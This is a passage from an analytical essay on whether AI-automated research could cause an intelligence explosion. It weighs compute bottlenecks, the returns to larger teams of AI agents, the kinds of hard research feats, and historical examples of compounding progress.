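Researchers also disagree about how much past progress depended on better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite both the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and a study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which argues that most of it lets models get more out of the data they have. Some improvements, such as filtering poor text out of the initial training data, are probably one-time gains. Practice environments look more promising as a continuing source of gains, because AI can help design them.

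### Getting more from each experiment

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could use its extra thinking to choose better experiments, as the models in the TasteVal test did. Suppose better choices make each unit of experimental computing power 2.3 times as useful. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort would rise from 2 to 4.6. This one-time improvement allows a bigger burst of progress but doesn't remove the ceiling. For runaway progress to continue, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments.

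Small experiments offer another way to save computing power. If researchers can predict how a method will perform in a large model by testing it in one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility, but point out that the saving changes the conditions for an explosion only if it grows, for example because AI gets better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

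Better algorithms could themselves keep reducing the computing power that each experiment needs. If an advance that doubles the number of AI researchers also halves that amount, thinking and experiments both double. Neither input then falls behind and limits the other, so research effort in the formula above doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for a runaway is again that λ exceeds β.

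This works best if the company stops making its largest models more powerful for a while. If it instead uses the better algorithms to train ever more powerful models and tests its ideas at that level, each experiment still takes at least as much compute, which is what Whitfill and Wu's second analysis assumes. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found evidence that some of the best algorithms help only at large scale, so a company could spend months improving methods for small models and find that they do little for large ones.

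### More chips and more money

All these calculations hold hardware fixed, which is reasonable for a period of months. Over several years, AI can help design chips, and its revenue can pay for more of them. The many-sector model by Davidson and colleagues includes both effects, and research in each sector also makes research in the others more productive. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Much as in Tadepalli's capability condition, tasks left to people set a ceiling, but the ceiling can rise faster than research gets harder.

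The financial loop can operate before AI transforms the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that it also works within a single company, where better models bring in revenue that buys chips and data. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still provide most of what these companies spend, so the loop currently depends more on investors' expectations than on what AI has already earned.

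This weakens the argument that limited computing power would prevent any intelligence explosion, but does much less to weaken the argument that it would prevent a sudden one. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the singularity arrives within six years, whereas the software scenario that worries many forecasters takes less than one. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, research can speed up only as fast as new computing power arrives, which depends on factories, electricity and planning permission. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

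## Whether many AI researchers can replace better ones

The sceptical argument's fourth premise is that running more copies of current AI systems would not produce the breakthroughs needed for an intelligence explosion. Even with enough chips for all their experiments, a million automated researchers might just reach the limits of their ability sooner. The strength of this objection depends on whether "more thinking" means more minds, faster minds or better minds.

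### More, faster and better minds

Jones's equation doesn't distinguish between having more researchers and having better ones. Research labour, L, doubles if a company hires twice as many researchers, if its researchers think twice as fast, or if each becomes twice as productive for some other reason. The equation therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds it implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak model could always replace a strong one.

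Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. But they point out that this could also make an explosion more likely, because a gain in ability would then be worth more than their model assumes. A sceptic who relies on the fourth premise therefore also has to argue that AI models will improve slowly.

Speed has an advantage over numbers because some work has to happen in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on work shared between people and AI, builds on Amdahl's law, a principle from computing. Under this law, the part of a job that can't be split up limits how much extra workers can shorten it. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, 10 of them spent on steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand agents would need just over 10 hours, while one agent working ten times as fast would need exactly 10.

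This makes Dwarkesh Patel's argument from speed stronger than an argument from the number of researchers alone, since a single researcher who works faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work. His estimate of fifty times a person's weekly output, which Noahpinion quotes, comes from speed and longer hours. The estimate is less convincing for experiments, because training runs consist partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Faster thinking can't shorten those calculations, though faster chips can.

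Chan and colleagues' estimate of the automated workforce combines the number of researchers with their speed. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives their estimate of 20 million researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The same tokens could come from 2 million researchers who each work ten times as fast. The two workforces count equally in Jones's equation, but the smaller one would finish sequential work sooner.

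### What larger teams of agents achieve

Naam bases his claim that extra agents bring speed more than ability on his October 2026 review of experiments. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, but he says the experiments are imperfect and he would like more data.

Published experiments mostly support his claim about the shape of the curve. *Agensh* (2026) describes teams of agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that rebuilt complex software within six hours. The score was the share of tests that the finished program passed. The table gives the average score for five programs and, separately, the results for pandoc, which the largest team worked on.

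| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points on average up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that, which is slightly worse than logarithmic. The average for the five programs instead rose mostly between 8 and 32 agents.

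An older experiment found a similar S-shaped curve. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) connected agents in networks, the largest with more than a thousand, and measured the quality of their output. Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off at about a hundred agents.

Some teams of AI agents perform worse once they grow past a certain size. *MECoBench* (2026) tested one to five agents on tasks in simulated physical environments, with a fixed budget of steps, and performance generally rose and then fell as the number of agents increased. In an experiment by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report. Smaller groups lacked evidence, while larger ones split into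 opposing camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

Returns did not diminish in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), which used a system that resolves conflicting edits to shared code as they arise. As the maximum number of programming agents rose from two to eight, total cost went from $199 to $429, but each percentage point of the score still cost $5 to $6. This suggests that good coordination can keep returns close to linear for a small team.

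Larger teams have more to coordinate. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and a thousand form almost half a million. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that as its organisations of agents grew, public communication grew faster than the number of agents, while code output grew more slowly. A shared evaluator can have the same effect, because it can check only so many results at a time. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models such a bottleneck with this formula, in which C is the useful work that N agents do:

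C(N) = C_max (1 − e^(−N/N₀))

Here C_max is the most work the system can ever do, and N₀ sets the number of agents at which returns start to level off. If N₀ is 100, then 100 agents do 63% of the maximum and 300 do 95%, so another million agents could add at most the remaining 5%. The formula describes the effect of a bottleneck but doesn't predict where real research teams would meet one. Better coordination or more evaluators could raise the limit.

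### Solving a problem sooner and solving a harder one

Most of these experiments measure the quality of a team's results, while the duplication parameter, λ, measures how much faster a larger group makes progress. Enlarging a team can improve quality only a little but speed up progress a lot, so test scores that stay flat as a team grows don't show that λ is close to zero.

Anthropic gave teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents tasks lasting up to 24 hours. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer, so the extra agents mainly saved time on these tasks.

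Saving time can still determine whether a problem gets solved. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on any given day. It would take nearly three years on average, so anyone who tried for a month would probably conclude that the problem was too hard. A thousand agents making independent attempts would have a 63% chance of finding the proof on the first day. But even a billion agents would fail if they all lacked a necessary idea and had no chance of finding it, or if they all made the same mistake. Adding agents also helps more when it is easy to recognise the one successful attempt, as it is when a computer can check a formal proof. In AI research, recognising a good idea may take an expensive experiment.

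Understanding AI also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley in which teams outscored single agents on some tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team finished. If this holds more widely, teams can produce better results, as well as faster ones. One possible reason is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a team can divide a long task into parts that fit within that limit.

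### How much a doubling of researchers adds

Models of an intelligence explosion usually have much better returns to adding researchers than Naam finds. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Chan and colleagues' 2.6-fold speed-up from doubling research labour corresponds to a λ of 1.40. Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He says this closely matches what economists have found for human teams.

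The difference is large when the workforce grows a lot. The table shows how many times faster research would go.

| λ | 100 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 126 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.4 | 631 | 15,849 |

A value of λ above 1 needs some justification. If a manufacturer doubles all its inputs, it can at least double its output by building a second, identical factory. Trammell points out that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. λ exceeds 1 only if researchers gain more by specialising and building on one another's ideas than they lose by duplicating work. Tadepalli's model, like many others, limits λ to at most 1.

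Chan and colleagues don't argue that such gains exist. Their figure of 1.40 is the average of Ho and Whitfill's historical estimates for three AI subfields, which measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each. As with other historical estimates, some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from growing computing power. The count also leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the second could bias estimates of the returns ratio in either direction.

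A more direct test compares a team with a single agent that does the same total amount of thinking. If λ were above 1, the team should do better. Researchers at Stanford ran this comparison on reasoning problems, using four models and five ways of organising a team. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the single agent was almost always as good or better, because teams risk losing information whenever one agent passes work to another. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, and teamwork helped weaker models more. The Microsoft and Berkeley results favour teams on some long tasks, so λ may depend on the kind of work. Neither study tested a whole research programme.

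A lower λ would not necessarily stop the loop. Chan and colleagues combine a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, which gives a returns ratio of about 1.4. If software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, as they assume from recent progress, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Historical growth rates constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than they constrain either number. If λ was 0.7 rather than 1.40 for the human researchers in the data, β was probably about 0.5, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The loop would still accelerate, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster.

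Lambert argues that near-identical models repeat one another's work, which would threaten the loop more if it lowered λ alone. Trammell also thinks that present models are at a severe disadvantage when working in parallel. Even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, they would all share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But Ord's estimate suggests that present agents lose no more to working in parallel than human teams do.

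AI researchers also have advantages in coordination. Naam quotes Patel on their "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer". Trammell notes that a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, without years of education, and that copies can share code and experimental records directly. He expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Later training could also make the copies more varied than a human team. But Patel also asked in *Questions about the Future of AI* how large the "parallelization penalty" would be when many workers each see only part of a problem.

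Trammell's main objection is to treating λ as constant however large the workforce becomes. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds. He argues that at any time there is a limit to how much research effort a field can absorb, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise it. What happens after automation depends on how fast the limit rises:

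- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

Nobody has good measurements of how fast the limit rises. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks we can't tell when from past growth rates alone.

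### The Navier–Stokes run

The most striking example of what many agents can do comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

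The agents did about 880,000 hours of work in total, or a century's worth for one agent. One agent working alone might not have needed a century, because it wouldn't have duplicated anyone's work. If λ was 0.6, then 10,000 agents worked about 250 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed about two and a half years, assuming it could have kept a coherent line of work going for that long.

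We can't estimate λ from this run, because that would require the same model to attempt the same problem with different numbers of agents, say 1, 100 and 1,000. OpenAI had earlier used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, but that problem was easier, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on Navier–Stokes. The company had not tried it because such runs are expensive.

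Brown gave most of the credit to the model, saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." His view supports Naam's claim that numbers are a poor substitute for ability, but it doesn't strengthen the case against an explosion much, because the purpose of automated AI research is to produce more capable models. Understanding AI points out that a swarm running AI experiments may make the next model more intelligent, even though the swarm itself doesn't become more intelligent.

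How much sooner that model arrives depends on how much adding AI researchers speeds up research. Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he didn't rule out three times. If λ is 0.6, a threefold speed-up would take about six times as much research effort, and a hundredfold speed-up more than 2,000 times as much.

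## Kinds of hard feat and which of them self-improvement needs

A thousand extra agents help a lot with some difficult jobs and hardly at all with others, because jobs are difficult for different reasons. The sceptical argument's third premise is that self-improvement would take repeated, coherent breakthroughs that compound. Whether AI could produce a run of them depends on what makes each one hard, and the word "breakthrough" describes only how impressive a result is.

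Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026) sorts the work of mathematicians along these lines. From lowest to highest, the levels are numerical calculation, symbolic manipulation (such as solving equations), proof, asking the right questions, and opening new fields. Computers took over calculation during the 20th century, software has largely taken over symbolic manipulation in the past 40 years, and AI is now taking over proof. Naam looks instead at how well a domain suits AI training. AI learns fastest where it can generate unlimited practice material and check the answers almost perfectly, all in software, without waiting for people or the physical world.

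Neither scheme was meant to cover large engineering projects or experiments that take years. The table below borrows from both and adds other sources of difficulty. Its six-way division is not established, and its second column gives rough judgements.

| What makes the feat hard | Likely returns to more thinking |
|---|---|
| Long labour of a known kind | Close to linear, as long as the work divides into parts |
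| A need for more of a measured input, such as training compute | Limited to making better use of the input |
| Search with a cheap check | Close to linear on one problem, but perhaps logarithmic across many |
| A new concept whose worth shows only later | Possibly nothing for a long time, then a jump |
| Waiting on slow or costly experiments | Good until every experiment is well chosen, then almost nothing |
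| A chain in which each step improves the ability to take the next | Compounding or fading, depending on the size and length of the steps |

Most real achievements are hard for more than one of these reasons.

### Labour and measured inputs

Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes, and the language Rust catches many of these mistakes automatically. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate the 535,496 lines by hand. In May 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated them in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

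Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. Early on, the agents undid one another's work by resetting files they shared, so he banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies of the code. When he kept seeing the same kind of mistake, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

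The port is strong evidence that AI can replace long labour, but the conditions were unusually good. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do. Bun also came with tests that make more than a million checks and work whatever language the program is written in. Two days after the first full run of these tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 faults that the tests had missed, mostly in places where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Labour is harder to hand over to AI when nobody has written down what counts as success.

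Other feats need a lot of something that thinking can't supply. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the atomic bomb as an example in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times). The Manhattan Project cost almost $2 billion. Only 4% of that went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Free design work at Los Alamos would therefore have saved very little, although cleverer plant designs might have saved more.

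Training compute plays a similar part in AI. Each further cut of the same percentage in a model's error requires multiplying the compute again. AI can get more out of the same compute by finding better algorithms. In December 2026, though, people were still raising the money and building the data centres. Mukunda puts the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected for the year at about $760 billion.

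### Search with a cheap check

Some solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of open problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. One is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check such a grid in a moment, however long it took to find.

AI made major progress on this kind of work in 2026. In August, an early version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on the blog thezvi. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 more, produced by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved roughly 9% of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims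 to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, only as much computing as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. Most of the solutions came from a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem fully even if it was "open", according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). By one ranking, the solved problems included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

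Progress on open problems was much slower before 2026. A website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that people had solved some of these years earlier and the site was only catching up.

The ten problems from August cost about $200 each to solve, while OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its attempt on the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Suppose the costs of all open problems are spread evenly over that range, with as many between $200 and $2,000 as between $200,000 and $2 million. Each tenfold increase in spending would then solve about the same number of extra problems, so returns across the whole field would be logarithmic, even though doubling the attempts on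 one hard problem nearly doubles the chance of solving it. A better model would make every problem cheaper to solve, bringing many more within reach at once. OpenAI hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve. That list would help outsiders estimate the real curve.

Even in mathematics, checking a solution is not always easy. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI released 722 papers in all and soon withdrew three, none of which had such a proof.

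### Concepts whose worth shows late

Ord argues that there is more to mathematics than proof, partly because there are too many possible questions to try them all. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but could not tell which ones mattered, would not reach most of the interesting ones before the stars burnt out. Human mathematicians find good questions without first listing the bad ones.

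New fields are even rarer. In the 19th century, mathematicians extended geometry to curved spaces and to more than three dimensions. Ord points out that someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Neither a shortage of labour nor a missing earlier result explains the delay.

A good concept can also look bad for a long time. In the 3rd century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. His critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. Patel notes in his podcast interview *Michael Nielsen* that nobody measured this shift until 1838. Copernicus had revived the theory in the meantime, but his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, as Patel explains in another interview, *Terence Tao*. A search that selected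 theories by the accuracy of their predictions would have rejected Copernicus's, even though it was the better theory.

Extra effort may therefore achieve nothing until the right concept is found, but the work that follows can be very productive. Ord thinks that proving theorems within a field has diminishing returns after a few decades, and that opening a new field puts new, important theorems within reach.

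In August 2026, Ord saw very little evidence either way about whether AI could find good questions. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, had described in Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson* what stronger evidence might look like. One route to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might be to connect two existing fields. A hint of such a connection emerged when the number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula from his work on the hypothesis, and Dyson recognised it from the study of atomic nuclei. Sanderson thought AI should be good at spotting such links because it has expert knowledge of both fields. The other route would be to build a whole new "mountain" of ideas first. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed two such mountains, which mathematicians had built over a long period. Sanderson considered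 building them a different skill from any that AI had shown.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. That alone doesn't show which route the proof took, but it does show that the possible need for a large body of new theory was a poor reason to think the problem was out of reach.

### Waiting and chains

Some knowledge comes only from slow experiments. Mukunda's example is curing cancer, where living systems can take years to respond. He thinks intelligence might help more of researchers' experiments succeed, but they would still have to wait for the results. Suppose a trial takes five years and one treatment in ten works. Perfect judgement about which treatments to test would make trials ten times as productive, but the first result would still take five years.

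People can sometimes replace a slow experiment with a faster one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, then ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could speed them up. Mukunda gives the example of the Wright brothers, who tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their rival Samuel Langley had far more money and an engine four times as powerful, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac because his small models didn't behave like the full-size machine. AI researchers also risk being misled by small-scale tests when they use a small training run to predict the result of a large one. By autumn 2026, models chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts in the TasteVal test, but large training runs still took months.

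In a chain, the result of each step becomes a tool for the next. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that runs on Gemini models, gave an early example. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that it made one part of Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. AI had therefore slightly sped up the making of its own successor. Halving the training time would take 69 rounds at 1% a round, but four at 20%.

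A long chain of tasks also requires reliability. Naam argues that fully autonomous self-improvement would require AI to string together many research tasks without help. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 dependent tasks, and one failure ruins everything after it, the agent finishes the sequence only 36% of the time. If it can recognise each failure and retry the task once, with an independent 95% chance of success, it finishes 95% of the time. An easy check is therefore useful for carrying out a long project as well as for finding a solution.

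### What kind of feat produced today's AI

Patel thinks the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was closer to the result of a search than to a new concept. He bases this on conversations with Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic. By the time Google researchers published the design in 2017, many people had already identified its main ingredient, attention, as a way to carry information across long texts and to train models in parallel. Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

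If the parts were available for two years, a large team of persistent researchers might well have put them together sooner. That is easier to say in hindsight, when nobody has to pick the right combination from all the plausible ones. But testing the idea took little time or hardware. The Google team trained the basic version in about 12 hours on eight chips and compared its translations with those of other systems. The transformer's much greater value, as the basis for general-purpose models, became clear only over the next few years. An early win is enough for a search to keep a good idea, and the transformer had one immediately, unlike Copernicus's theory, which lost to its rival on the obvious test.

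Compute-optimal training is about how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. The standard advice from 2020 was to put most of any increase into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their Chinchilla model then outperformed one four times its size that had used the same amount of compute. This advance took careful work and a lot of computing power, but no new concept. The 2020 advice had also come from careful experiments, so a check that uses little compute can mislead a field for a couple of years even when it is done carefully.

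Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a model for correct answers, produced the models that reason at length before they reply. The basic idea was decades old, but Douglas told Patel (2025) that it had finally worked in language models, though with conclusive results only in mathematics and competitive programming. One reason it took so long is that a model must already solve some of the problems to earn any rewards to learn from, and early language models solved too few. Better initial training made reinforcement learning usable, as one step enables the next in a chain.

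A lot of other progress came from less glamorous work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from new ways to filter and artificially generate text, which Patel sees as ordinary work for machine-learning researchers.

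These cases favour the engineering view, but a list of past successes can't include a concept that nobody has thought of yet. Naam notes that even the best models struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience. More engineering might fix that, or the fix might require an idea that looks unpromising at first.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Patel's comparison of AI research with mathematics rests partly on their different aims. Mathematicians want understanding, and they care about many obscure conjectures mainly because trying to settle them might lead to new theory. The invention of group theory, for example, mattered far more than the answer to any one puzzle. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, whether or not anyone can explain why the methods work. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory over the past 15 years.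 An AI that could only work through well-defined problems might therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He agrees with Ord that AI has shown little ability to ask profound questions, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

Patel also concedes that AI has progressed more on easily checked mathematical tasks, such as finding counterexamples, than on developing new theories. That imbalance matters less in a field that needs little new theory.

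Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics on X, raised the harder problem of first defining a score for AI to improve, one that rewards real progress and that a model can't cheat. She considers this most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that initial training already has such a score, because its whole purpose is to reduce a model's error on text the model hasn't seen. For general ability, he suggested testing how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

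His reply is convincing for initial training. The other tests might tell us a lot about a finished model, but running them on every new idea would take much more work than checking a proof. They would also be less reliable, because a model that had played many similar games could do well without being any better at learning, whereas a proof checker rejects any proof with a gap.

Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks. In their own trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. If the chasm persists, Patel's comparison applies only to the part of AI research that resembles proof, and people would still have to choose the questions.

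The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI's gains in mathematics and coding would carry over to other work. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares AI companies to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard subjects well, so the country could sensibly give its best students the most important jobs. But it wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world doesn't need that much of it. Hanson suspects clever people have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks for learning that an AI could pick up from mathematics. He expects even an explosion in mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through most of the economy.

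Hanson also cites economic evidence. If AI made programmers much more productive, he would expect the total pay of programmers to rise noticeably, and it hasn't. A blog reader replied that coding agents had been obviously useful for only about a year, and that most companies had not yet gone through an annual round of pay reviews and hiring plans with them. Hanson also says that AI companies' revenue has levelled off, which is hard to reconcile with the threefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues report.

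Hanson and Patel are partly talking about different things. Hanson doubts that a *model* with superhuman mathematical skill could easily learn other jobs, while Patel expects training *methods* to carry over. Google's researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. Companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, then found them useful in many other fields. Hanson could be right about today's models even if an AI that is good only at AI research discovers a method that helps train models for everything else. But that method would still require training data, and data about skills that people have never written down would still be scarce.

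His doubt also mainly concerns how far an explosion would reach. If AI research consists mostly of mathematics and coding, an AI that improved only at those could still speed up that research long before it could do most other jobs.

### What each side needs

Any self-improving loop is a chain of steps, so both sides have to explain what each step requires. On the engineering view, labour, computing power and search with results that are easy to check are enough to build each improved system, and the necessary experiments don't take too long. No step requires an idea of historic importance. If this is right, how the chain progresses depends on the returns ratio and how long each step takes.

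The third premise holds only if some of the links require a new concept that no early test would favour, and such links keep turning up. If only one concept were missing, people might supply it, and the AI systems could then exploit the easy discoveries that came with it. The sceptic's argument also requires AI to be little better than people at finding these concepts, which nobody has yet tested well.

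Progress could speed up considerably even if conceptual gaps kept recurring. Suppose that ten years of progress at the human pace consist of eight years of engineering and two years stuck for lack of an idea. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast but finds ideas no sooner, the ten years shrink to 2.8, which makes progress about 3.6 times as fast. Even with instant engineering, progress could be at most five times as fast. That limit would prevent a runaway but still allow a large burst. If the missing ideas accounted for eight of the ten years, the greatest possible speed-up would be only 25%.

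Nobody has measured this split for AI. Douglas estimates that the transformer came two years late, which would fit the smaller share, but this is one person's judgement about one idea. A sceptic who expects progress to stay near its present pace has to assume something closer to the larger share, and the history of compute-optimal training and reinforcement learning offers little support for that.

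## Whether anyone has sustained breakthroughs that compound

Part of the third premise is that no person or society has produced the repeated, coherent and compounding breakthroughs that self-improvement would need. Breakthroughs are *repeated* if they keep coming over many rounds. They are *coherent* if they work together in one system, as a better wing and a better engine do in an aircraft. They are *compounding* if each one increases the ability to make the next.

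Compounding gains need not accelerate, because rising difficulty can cancel them out, so the table lists the pace separately. Its scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Repeated | Coherent | Compounding | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scientists | A few times | Often | Weakly | Limited by one brain and one career |
| Scientific institutions | Yes | Mostly within fields | Yes | Disputed, perhaps steady |
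| Moore's law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steady for decades |
| Iron and machine tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow, because people did the designing |
| World population and technology | Yes | Loosely | Yes | Accelerated until the 1960s |

### Scientists, chips and tools

Einstein came close to passing all three tests for a decade. He published special relativity in 1905 and extended it to gravity in 1915, but then spent some thirty years on a unified theory that never worked. His discoveries gave him better ideas to work with but didn't improve his brain. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, Chiang asks what recursive self-improvement would look like for human beings, using IQ as a stand-in for intelligence. A clever person would have to make someone cleverer, who could then do the same, and nobody has done that.

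Institutions outlast scientists' careers and build instruments that make further discoveries possible. But every new scientist has to learn the field from the beginning, and a discovery in geology rarely helps a particle physicist.

Moore's law is a better example. Engineers use computers to design and check new chips, so each generation of chips helps to make the next. The gains also have to be coherent, because a new chip works only if its design, materials and manufacturing fit together. The industry kept this up for more than four decades, which refutes the historical claim in its broadest form. But the pace was steady, and maintaining it took ever more research, which the computers couldn't do on their own.

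Dean Ball would call this weak recursion, in which a technology helps make better versions of itself. In Hyperdimensional, he adds the example of railways, which carried the materials for laying more track, and argues that such loops are the historical norm. Robin Hanson described the same pattern in a 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky republished in a book of their debate. One type of tool helps people improve another, which can in turn, directly or through other tools, help them improve the first. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) questions whether machines that design machines would be a radical break from this history.

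However, no tool has planned and built its own successor, which is what Ball means by strong recursion. The historical claim is therefore true of strong recursion but false of weak recursion. A sceptic who relies on it has to show that an explosion needs strong recursion from the start. AI could speed up research considerably while people still choose what to research, and strong recursion would become necessary only as people handed that choice to AI too.

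### A species that did accelerate

The strongest candidate for a society whose gains compounded and sped up is humanity as a whole. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population improves its technology faster. For most of history, better technology also fed more people instead of making them richer. The simplest version of the model is:

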